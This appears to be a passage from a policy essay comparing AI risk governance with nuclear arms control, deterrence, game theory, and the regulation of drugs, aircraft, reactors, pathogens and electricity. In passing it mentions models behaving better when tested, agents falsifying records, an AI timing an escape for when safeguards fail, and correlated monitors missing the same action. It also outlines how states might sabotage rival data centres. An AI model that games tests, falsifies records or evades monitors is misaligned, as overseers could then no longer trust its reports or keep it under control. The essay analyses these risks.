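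Attempts to hide information sometimes revealed it. In 1940, Soviet scientists noticed that the names of prominent physicists had disappeared from the journals and guessed that the United States was working on a bomb. In August 1945, the American government published an official report on the project, then deleted a sentence about a technical problem with reactors when it issued the next edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions sentence by sentence and learned that the problem was important.

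Ord infers that even an AI developer with security as good as Los Alamos's would lose its key ideas within roughly two months to two years. Some people have suggested building more powerful AI first and working on safety just before it reaches general intelligence. If rivals are only months behind, the leader will have almost no time for that work, so Ord wants safety research to proceed alongside development. He acknowledges that the Soviet spy networks were unusual and that no other wartime power had comparable success.

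His range of two months to two years is therefore uncertain, but his advice only requires the lead to be short. Theft could also matter more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945 but didn't test one until 1949, because they had to find uranium and build reactors. Someone who stole a model's weights could use them as soon as they had enough chips.

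According to Ord, one of the most important secrets about the atomic bomb was that it could be built, because governments hesitate to fund something that might not work. The bombing of Hiroshima removed that doubt, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its programme. A public demonstration of superintelligence would likewise show every rival that the investment could succeed.

### What the Baruch Plan offered

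After the war, American officials seriously considered giving up their nuclear monopoly. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a public power company, published a plan that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had helped write. It proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would have them all if the agreement collapsed.

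Los Alamos National Laboratory describes this plan as relying more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations that June, put more weight on punishment. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists his main changes. He wanted violators punished swiftly, possibly by atomic attack, with no country able to veto the punishment. He also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium resources before the United States gave up anything important, which meant the Americans would have learned a great deal and lost little if the talks then failed.

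The Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Countries would destroy all atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, keep their veto, and punish violations under their own domestic laws. Since only the United States had any bombs, it would have disarmed first and relied on Soviet promises. In the final vote in December 1946, ten countries supported the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

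Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than one sufficient cause. The two countries distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. By the middle of 1946 American officials had lost hope and were negotiating for propaganda, while Soviet officials also hoped to learn about the American programme. Both countries kept working on bombs throughout the talks.

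The vote is weak evidence that international control cannot work, because by then neither side was really trying to achieve it. Zaidi and Dafoe draw the more limited conclusion that radical plans can win official support when a technology is alarming and ordinary politics seems to have failed. Some supporters will be hard-headed rather than idealistic. The American secretary of state, James Byrnes, accepted an early plan after finding that the bomb gave him no advantage in talks with the Soviets. They add that such support can disappear within months, and that officials often improvise with poor information.

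### How much one case can support

The failure of the Baruch Plan is a single case, so Zaidi and Dafoe put less weight on that outcome than on how officials formed their beliefs and made decisions. A single case can still disprove a sweeping claim, such as that no government would ever consider giving up a decisive weapon.

Five powers tried to build a bomb during the war, so Ord can make some comparisons and see, for example, which technical obstacles stopped several of them. But the programmes were not independent trials, because they depended on the same physics, took place in the same war, and employed scientists who had read one another's papers. We can also learn little from them about companies competing in peacetime. Ord accepts this and uses the history to identify possible dangers and strategies, without assuming that events will repeat themselves.

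### A Manhattan Project for AI

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop advanced AI before anyone else. The American energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

At its peak in 1944, the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people and cost 0.4% of American economic output for the year, according to Ord. Its total cost, however, was only about nine days of the country's war spending. Physicists knew roughly how a bomb would work, and a test would show whether they had succeeded. Nobody has a comparable design for a superintelligence that people can control, so an urgent, well-funded AI project might build a superintelligence without a way to control it.

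Rebecca Gibbons criticised the comparison in War on the Rocks in September 2026. She recalls that Albert Einstein signed a letter in 1939 warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb, and that he later considered it his biggest regret. She argues more broadly that the American government needs time to deal with the many threats from advanced AI, and that a race would leave it less time.

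The wartime record supports her. The United States and Britain started their projects largely out of fear of a German bomb, yet Ord finds that they did surprisingly little spying on the German programme until after the Normandy landings in June 1944. By the end of that year they had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the project continued. By Szilard's account, Byrnes argued that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. People could likewise continue a crash programme for AI after the original reason for it had gone.

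Anyone who proposes an AI race should therefore first establish how close the rival is and decide what evidence would justify stopping. The bomb project was not necessarily a mistake in 1939, when nobody could rule out a German bomb.

Gibbons also objects that the unelected heads of a few companies decide whether to release powerful models. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, but Congress can impeach a president and officers can refuse an illegal order. A supporter of a government project could use this objection to argue for such a project, since it would put elected officials in charge. Gibbons would instead have the government regulate everyone who develops AI, which would give the public some control without starting a race.

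Another difference is that no enemy could reach the American bomb factories in 1944. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI, argue that an AI project on this scale would be visible to satellites and open to attack. It would also depend on top researchers, many of them Chinese citizens. They argue that China would not wait quietly to be dominated, so the most likely result is a dangerous confrontation. They propose that the United States and China instead deter each other from seeking dominance through AI.

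### Mutual assured destruction

By the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. Strategists called this mutual assured destruction, or MAD. The American defence secretary Robert McNamara judged that being able to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry would be enough to deter an attack.

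MAD depends on three conditions:

- **Survivable forces.** Each side needs weapons that a first strike cannot destroy, such as missiles on hidden submarines. Otherwise each has a reason to attack before the other does.
- **Attribution.** The victim must know who attacked. Satellites and radar can usually trace a large missile attack to its source.
- **A clear line.** Both sides must know which act would bring retaliation. A nuclear attack on a country's territory is hard to confuse with anything else.

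The balance was never as secure as the theory suggests. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist, and disaster may have been avoided only because the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. The two governments also had to act deliberately to protect the balance. In 1972 they signed a treaty limiting missile defences, because a country that could shield itself might be tempted to strike first.

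Mutually assured destruction deterred both sides from using nuclear weapons, but it did not stop them from building tens of thousands. Deterrence could survive this buildup because extra warheads add little once a country can reliably retaliate. Zaidi and Dafoe see no similar plateau in the strategic value of AI, so a country slightly behind in AI may have more to fear than one with slightly fewer warheads.

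### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each country would hold back from a bid for superintelligence because it expected its rivals to sabotage the project. Their argument has five premises:

1. A country that built a superintelligence and controlled it could dominate its rivals, and a country that lost control of one could destroy them.
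2. Rivals can detect such a project before it succeeds.
3. They can disable it fairly easily, and its owner cannot protect it.
4. They would rather disable it than accept the danger, and its owner knows this.
5. The owner would rather hold back than lose the project or risk a wider conflict.

Therefore, no country will make an open bid for superintelligence, and its arrival will be delayed.

Sabotage could begin with spying and move on to secret interference, such as damaging a model's weights or making chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply would come next, and missile strikes later. The owner could bury the data centre, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and that the whole project could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. They think MAIM already describes the relationship between the leading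 AI powers.

The two forms of deterrence differ on every condition:

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat should prevent | Using weapons | Completing a project |
| What must stay vulnerable | Cities | Data centres |
| What must survive | Weapons for retaliation | Each side's means of sabotage |
| Attribution | Usually clear for a large attack | Often unclear, because secret sabotage can look like a fault |
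| Line | Nuclear attack | A "destabilizing" AI project |
| When the threat is carried out | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |

Hendrycks and colleagues favor secret cyberattacks because training often goes wrong by itself, which makes sabotage hard to attribute. But a developer who blames a software fault will repair it and carry on, so hidden sabotage delays a project without deterring anyone. A developer could also mistake a real fault for an attack and retaliate. They respond that each side's willingness to use sabotage should be common knowledge. That would strengthen deterrence, but it could also make mistaken retaliation more likely.

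How governments responded when rivals were building the bomb is a closer test of MAIM than MAD is. The United States did not attack the Soviet programme in the late 1940s, when it alone had nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s it considered crippling China's programme and decided against it. The Allies did sabotage the plant in occupied Norway that supplied Germany with heavy water, but they were already at war with Germany. Later attacks on nuclear programmes, such as the Stuxnet computer program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, were aimed at much weaker states. On this record, sabotage between great powers in peacetime is far from assured. Supporters can reply that hacking a data centre is easier to deny than bombing a reactor, and that a rival's superintelligence would threaten states more than a rival's first bombs did.

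### Seeing a project and deciding when to strike

Critics of MAIM doubt that a country could tell when its rival was close to superintelligence. A data centre running a model that answers customers' questions looks much the same from above as one running a model that is designing its successor. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spies need only break into the phones or messaging software that a company's employees use. Countries could also let inspectors in, perhaps with AI systems that check a project's code and report only whether it complies. Spying on employees' messages would reveal what developers intend, but it would be less useful for judging how capable a model is, because the developers themselves find that out only by testing it.

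Another problem is where to draw the line. An obvious candidate is an "intelligence recursion", Hendrycks and colleagues' term for AI systems doing all the research needed to build better AI systems. But companies hand over research to AI gradually, so no particular day separates a helpful tool from an independent researcher. David Abecassis of MIRI argued in 2025 that full automation would be too late and too vague a line. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves call setting thresholds a "wicked" problem, one without a clear boundary or a final solution. They want governments to explain in advance which actions would provoke which responses, but this helps only if both governments can recognise the forbidden action when it happens.

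A vague line and poor information also encourage early attacks. Under MAD, a government can wait to see whether an attack is real because its submarines would survive it. A government that waits under MAIM may find that its rival has finished its project, so it has a reason to act on weak evidence, and the rival has a reason to hide the project or hurry. To limit the damage, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend cyberattacks instead of missiles, data centres far from cities, and eventually switches that would let several countries jointly turn off a project.

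These precautions are reasonable, but they undermine one of MAIM's supposed advantages. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium partly because nobody could verify it, and say that MAIM needs no lengthy treaty negotiations. Yet inspections, agreed thresholds and shared switches would all have to be negotiated. In a 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and his co-author Adam Khoja defended deterrence as the best option available. They may be right that countries will spy on and sabotage one another's AI projects whatever anyone recommends, but that doesn't show the result will be stable.

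### Two games

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do, can show why people disagree about racing. Suppose that countries A and B must each decide whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. Each values the possible outcomes like this:

- 100 for winning the race and controlling the superintelligence
- 60 if neither country builds one
- 20 if the rival wins and controls it
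- 0 if anyone loses control

If both countries race, each has an even chance of winning. The numbers are invented, but the results depend mainly on their order.

Suppose first that whoever wins has a 10% chance of losing control. A country that races alone can expect 90% of 100, or 90, while its rival can expect 18. If both race, each can expect 54. A's result comes first in each cell:

| | B holds back | B races |
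|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 60, 60 | 18, 90 |
| A races | 90, 18 | 54, 54 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who would do better if both stayed silent, but who each have a reason to confess. A does better by racing whether B holds back (90 rather than 60) or races (54 rather than 18), and the same is true of B. Both therefore race and get 54 each, although they would have got 60 each if both had held back.

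Now suppose that competition makes developers so careless that a race between two countries ends in loss of control 80% of the time, while a country racing alone still has a 10% risk:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 60, 60 | 18, 90 |
| A races | 90, 18 | 12, 12 |

This is Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The philosopher Bertrand Russell compared nuclear crises to it in 1959. If A is sure that B will race, A does better by giving way, because it scores 18 instead of 12. Each country therefore tries to convince the other that it will never give way, and announcing a Manhattan Project could make sense as a way to do this. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the announcement would not help, because B would race anyway.

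With these values, the game becomes Chicken only if the risk in a two-sided race is above 70%. Chicken also requires that a country prefer defeat to catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". A leader who believed it would value a rival's victory at 0, the same as losing control, and would race even if the rival was certain to race too.

The threat of sabotage is meant to lower the payoff of 90 that a country expects from racing alone. Suppose the country gets 40 if its project is sabotaged, counting the resulting hostility. Racing alone then beats holding back only if sabotage has less than a 60% chance of success. MAIM therefore works only if sabotage is reliable, and a government that doubts that its rival's hackers would succeed has little reason to be deterred.

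In ordinary arms races, countries can sustain cooperation by punishing cheating later, for example by building more warheads. That may not work in a race to superintelligence, because the winner might gain a permanent lead.

### When the winner loses control

With the same values, a risk of losing control above 40% removes the temptation to race alone. At 50%, racing alone has an expected value of 50, which is less than the 60 from holding back. If both countries believe the risk is this high, and each trusts the other to hold back, neither has a reason to race.

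But countries still need to trust each other to hold back, because at a 50% risk, a country that expects its rival to race gets 30 by joining in and 10 by holding back. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. Even at a 90% risk, joining the race is slightly better, at 6 against 2, unless a second competitor increases the risk further. Racing gains a country nothing, whatever its rival does, only if loss of control is certain.

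People who put the risk of disaster at 5% or 10%, like the typical AI researcher in surveys, are therefore likely to see a Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agreement needs enforcement. Those who expect near-certain disaster see almost nothing to gain from winning the race and think that governments mainly need to be convinced of the danger. If one government thinks the risk is 10% and another thinks it is 50%, the first will want to race and the second may follow because it expects to be left behind otherwise. Good evidence about the risk could thus do more to prevent a race than a threat would, provided that both governments believed it.

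Companies face similar incentives, but a government can make rules for all the companies in its territory and punish those that break them. No authority has that power over the United States and China.

### Calls to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in which he called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay.

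Altman's quick response fits a Stag Hunt, where companies are willing to cooperate once they see others do so. But admitting evaluators is a small concession compared with delaying a product, so the promises do not show that the companies would slow down together. A joint slowdown would be harder if even one large competitor stayed out. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that month that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat. President Trump has also been reluctant to add restrictions because he wants the United States to keep its lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

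### The dialogue between the United States and China

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, to meet by November, after a summit in Washington in September 2026. The two governments also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The dialogue's name does not imply that either government expects a superintelligence as defined here, because Trump's officials use "super intelligence" for AI in general (Rediff, 2026, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*).

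According to The Straits Times, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to prevent misunderstandings. Shared tests might give both governments the same evidence of danger, which could help in a Stag Hunt but would help much less in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side would still want to race.

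Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Xi called for the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The agreement extends one from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

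The new promise addresses a real danger, but it concerns how armed forces use AI, not how fast companies develop it. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether a human had made a decision or merely approved a machine's choice. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, a phrase that could mean almost anything. On the same day, Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

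It is unclear from press accounts of the summit whether officials have held a formal session of the dialogue, but the competition continues. Three days before the leaders met, the American government restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, Global Times reports. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

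The nearest nuclear precedent for the AI incident channel is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline gave leaders a way to correct a dangerous misunderstanding, but both countries went on enlarging their arsenals for years. The AI channel could likewise stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Slowing the AI race would require limits that each country could verify, and neither government has offered any.

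## Comparisons with medicines, aircraft, nuclear power, pathogens and electricity

Many hazards fit neither toy law nor arms control, including medicines, passenger aircraft, nuclear reactors, dangerous viruses kept in laboratories, and electricity. Each has its own method of control, which might suit AI better than recalls or treaties.

### Medicines

A company must persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it in the United States. The company tests the drug on animals and then on people. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers, while Phase II and III trials measure safety and benefit in patients. The FDA studies the results and can refuse approval. After approval, it can still demand further trials, collect reports of side effects and remove the drug from the market.

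Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation, which combines compulsory testing with a regulator's veto over what the company does next. The veto gives companies a reason to run better trials, which the regulator then uses to make its decision. Toy law requires testing but gives the regulator no such veto. Drug companies also have a long-term reason to behave well, because their profits depend on new drugs that the same regulator must approve. Frontier AI developers also depend on new products, so they would have a similar incentive under approval regulation.

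The FDA's veto has stopped at least one disaster that nobody foresaw. In 1960 its reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, because she found the evidence of its safety inadequate. She did not know that it caused severe malformations in unborn children, and about 10,000 were affected worldwide. A regulator that had to prove harm before acting would have let the drug through. This is a strong argument for placing the burden of proof on AI developers too.

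Approved medicines can do great damage. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale from 1999 to 2004, and the FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues estimated that it caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. But each patient's injury was separate, and doctors could stop prescribing the drug.

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that drug approval, as it stands, would work for frontier AI. A drug remains the same molecule, so researchers can combine results from thousands of patients. But developers and customers keep changing an AI model by retraining it or adding software, and it is unclear which changes would create a new product. A failed drug is harmless while it stays in storage, whereas thieves can steal a model that its developer never released. A regulator might therefore have to approve large training runs or data centres as well as products.

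The statistics of drug trials apply poorly to AI. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, because a higher rate would produce at least one case in at least 95% of such trials. If a chatbot passes 3,000 test conversations and then holds 100 million a day, the same calculation allows up to 100,000 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the test resembles later use, which is false if the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

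Drug regulators know roughly what to look for, such as liver damage. AI testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses mostly check for dangers that people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this testing with the stress tests that American regulators ran on mortgage companies before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Enforcement is imperfect even for medicines. Of 85 follow-up studies that companies had promised for drugs approved in 2008, they had completed only 26 five years later. AI regulators would start with much less information about the companies, although the enormous computing needs of frontier training would make it hard to hide.

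Carpenter and Ezell do not regard these obstacles as permanent. Drug approval took most of a century to develop. A 1906 American law let officials remove dangerous drugs from sale but not block new ones. Congress did not require evidence of safety before sale until 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than 100 people. But Carpenter and Ezell concede that gradual learning may be too slow for the worst AI risks, since a catastrophe could be hard to recover from. Approval, like the tests Tegmark proposes, would be better suited to the risk that an AI gives instructions for biological weapons than to the risk of losing control of it.

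### Aircraft

An aircraft manufacturer must show that each new design meets detailed safety rules before an airline can use it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, expects any failure that would destroy the aircraft to have a probability of less than about one in a billion per hour of flight. One aircraft would have to fly non-stop for 114,000 years to reach a billion hours, so engineers cannot test this directly. They calculate the probability from the failure rates of parts and add backups where it is too high.

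Aviation safety also depends on investigating crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, can demand evidence from airlines and manufacturers. Its job is to find the cause and recommend changes, while courts deal with blame. After two Comet airliners broke up over the Mediterranean in 1954, British investigators put a fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked, and manufacturers everywhere learned from the result.

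The system still makes terrible mistakes. Software on Boeing's 737 MAX could push the nose down if a single sensor was faulty, and the FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own staff. A crash in Indonesia in October 2018 killed 189 people. Less than five months later, before the investigation had finished, a second crash killed 157 in Ethiopia. Regulators then grounded the aircraft worldwide.

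AI would benefit from an accident investigator of this kind. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face without legal power to demand access. A permanent public body could have examined the earlier warnings too. Its work would be harder than investigating a plane crash, because some of the agents had falsified records. Developers also replace models so quickly that the lessons from one may not apply to the next.

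The main limit of the comparison with aircraft is severity. The deadliest aviation accident, at Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people, but investigators and regulators were still there to learn from it. Investigating a loss of control over a weaker AI system can likewise make another less likely, but nobody could investigate an accident that killed everyone.

### Nuclear power

The operator of a nuclear reactor must make the case in advance that it is safe, because engineers cannot wait for enough accidents to measure the risk. Regulators compare the calculated risk with published limits or targets. The American regulator's benchmark for serious damage to the fuel is once in every 10,000 years that a reactor operates.

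Engineers calculate such figures through probabilistic risk assessment. They list events that could start an accident and draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would let the accident happen. They multiply the probabilities of the failures if an accident requires several independent ones, and add them if any one of several rare failures is enough.

Suppose a reactor loses grid power once every ten years. It has two emergency generators, either of which can run the cooling pumps, and each fails to start 2% of the time. If both fail, there is a 10% chance that staff cannot restore power before the fuel melts.

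- Both generators fail: 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004
- The fuel melts: 0.1 × 0.0004 × 0.1 = 0.000004 a year, or once in 250,000 years

This estimate assumes that the generators fail independently. Suppose that contaminated fuel disables both of them once in every 1,000 times they are needed. The chance that both fail becomes 0.0004 + 0.001 = 0.0014, most of which comes from the shared fault, and the reactor fuel melts about once in 71,000 years.

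If the reactor also faces a flood that happens once in 1,000 years, cuts off the grid, ruins both generators and prevents any repair, that flood alone makes it ten times as dangerous as the American benchmark. Something like this happened at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, when an earthquake cut the power lines, a tsunami flooded the generators, and fuel melted in three reactors.

The calculations seem to have been too optimistic. Five power reactors, including one at Three Mile Island in 1979 and one at Chernobyl in 1986, have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. The sample is small and includes old designs, so this rate is a poor guide to the risk from a new reactor.

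AI developers lack nearly all the information that a fault tree needs. Engineers have records of thousands of pumps and generators, but nobody knows how often a model develops harmful goals. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where people cannot assign them. Carpenter and Ezell add that with AI we may be unable even to list what could go wrong, and the calculated total leaves out the risk from any event missing from the tree.

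Shared faults would also matter more. Suppose three AI monitors each miss 1% of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, all three will miss only one dangerous action in a million, but if they are copies of the same model, they may all miss the same one in a hundred. An AI system trying to escape might also look for a moment when a backup safeguard is broken, which a generator can't do.

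The operator's duty to set out a complete argument is still worth copying. Like calculating a Compton constant, this duty would make developers reveal their assumptions, such as which safeguards they thought were independent.

Reactor accidents fall between aircraft accidents and nuclear war in severity. About 30 people died within months of the Chernobyl explosion. Estimates of later cancer deaths range from about 4,000 among the most exposed people to tens of thousands across Europe. The authorities relocated roughly 350,000 people.

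### Pathogens

Unlike a reactor or an aircraft, a virus can make copies of itself. If each infected person infects two others every five days and nobody intervenes, one escaped infection leads to about a thousand new cases in the tenth round, after 50 days, and more than a million in the twentieth, after 100 days. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed around 50 million people, so the worst cases are comparable in scale to nuclear war.

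Viruses have escaped from laboratories. The last person known to have died of smallpox, in 1978, was a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England. In 2004 the SARS virus infected researchers in Beijing and spread to other people, one of whom died.

Laboratories therefore work at one of four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for microbes that do not normally make healthy people ill. At Level 3, used for tuberculosis, air flows into the room and filters clean it on the way out. At Level 4, used for Ebola, staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or handle the virus inside sealed cabinets. In 2023 Anthropic borrowed this idea for its AI Safety Levels, which called for stricter precautions for more dangerous models. Biologists usually know what an organism does before they choose a biosafety level for it, but developers may discover what a model can do only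 after training it.

Biologists also provide the best-known example of scientists pausing their own work. In 1974 Paul Berg and colleagues asked other researchers to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work, with containment that matched the estimated risk. They postponed the most dangerous experiments and recommended using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued rules in 1976 and relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated.

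Asilomar shows that researchers can pause their work over a danger nobody has yet observed. That pause was easier than an AI pause would be, because the field was small, had no products to sell and depended on public money that officials could withhold. The participants also largely left deliberate misuse out of their discussions.

Later disputes have been harder to settle. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States reported making versions of bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters said the work would help health officials recognise dangerous strains in nature. Critics feared an accident, or that terrorists would copy the work. An American advisory board first asked the researchers to leave out key details, then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012. The American government stopped funding some experiments of this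 kind from 2014 to 2017, and President Trump ordered another pause in 2025.

Both sides tried to calculate the risk. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that a year of such work in one laboratory had a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied that his laboratory would cause one less than once in 33 billion years. The estimates differ by a factor of millions, although laboratories have kept accident records for decades. Developers who try to calculate the risk from superintelligence have much less data.

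Pathogens are the best of these comparisons for a model that has escaped or whose weights are public, since removing most of the copies may not end the danger. Health workers eradicated smallpox, but they had a vaccine, the virus lived only in people, and its rash made cases easy to recognize. A copy of a model on a disk has no such visible sign to help people find it. However, the model needs suitable chips to run, which makes its spread easier to limit than that of a virus.

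The comparison with pathogens misleads on intelligence and usefulness. A virus cannot study the people trying to contain it or share what it learns with its other copies. And no one earns money by releasing Ebola, the way companies do by releasing AI models.

### Electricity and "AI as Normal Technology"

Electricity spread without a treaty or a licence for each new invention. Early wiring caused fires, so American insurers supported a testing laboratory in the 1890s and helped write a national electrical code. Fuses and circuit breakers now cut the current when there is a fault, and inspectors check the wiring. Accidents usually affect one person or building, though a grid failure can leave millions without power.

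Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" but still expect it to transform the economy. They think this will take decades, because companies must turn new methods into products and organisations must then change how they work. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factories gained much from it only after owners redesigned them around production lines and reorganised the work.

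They see the same delay in AI. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Where errors can do serious harm, people have good reason to wait. A program from Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

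Narayanan and Kapoor think that most of the harm from AI, like most of the benefit, comes from its use, so slow adoption gives people time to notice problems. For example, if a robot stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly, people would switch it off long before anyone let it run a factory. They call catastrophic loss of control a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show that the true risk is zero.

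They recommend policies that build resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is advertising shoes or stealing passwords, so they would rather improve email filters and account security than try to make the model harmless. They reject non-proliferation, which limits who can have powerful AI. They think it would fail as training gets cheaper, and would leave everyone dependent on a few companies whose models share the same flaws.

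They admit that the two approaches can conflict. Publishing powerful models gives defenders better tools and reduces the power of large companies, but it would make a superintelligence harder to control. They cautiously favour publication for now and want governments to be ready to change course.

### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

AI Futures Project objects that the boldest users, not the most careful ones, determine how fast AI is adopted. Few hospitals have installed advanced diagnostic systems, but 76% of doctors in one survey said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. More importantly, AI companies can adopt their own models at once and use them to build better ones. The forecasters also doubt that the twenty years spent on self-driving cars show a fixed limit on learning, since some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice.

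In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that a system cannot remove outside limits, such as laws and the time experiments take, by improving its own design. They also said that controlling AI did not seem particularly hard. The first point is persuasive for building factories or testing drugs, but much weaker for writing software or breaking into computers, where a capable system can do most of the work without anyone's cooperation.

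The two authors have since conceded part of this. Their May 2026 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, says that an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their case for resilience therefore depends on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, rather than on AI spreading as slowly as electricity did.

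The paper has a good precedent for cybersecurity. Programs called fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to find flaws, have outperformed people for years and are free to anyone. Defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. The paper acknowledges that defence went less well on the early internet, when teenagers could knock major websites offline, and that many schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. It suggests guarding against biological attacks by screening DNA orders, as Ball does, and tracking dangerous materials.

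They also warn, fairly, that restricting a useful technology because of a prediction can do harm. The American government once treated encryption software as a weapon and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Officials later gave up most of these controls, and encryption made online banking possible. But a superintelligence might enable someone to carry out a far larger crime than the ones people can hide with encryption, so a mistake about superintelligence could do more harm.

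Other critics accept the economic argument but reject the rest. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asks whether AI belongs with electricity, the car and the internet. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, he agrees that AI's effects on jobs are slow but thinks its unexpected abilities make it abnormally dangerous. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but considers this the wrong question. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) calls AI "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet.

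### What 2026 suggests

Makrehchi proposes tests of whether AI is still following the normal pattern. One is whether workers, schools and courts can adapt within years. Another is whether audits and incident reports reduce harm faster than new systems create it.

The American economy passed the first test in early 2026. Thompson noted that growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, although national averages can hide losses in particular occupations.

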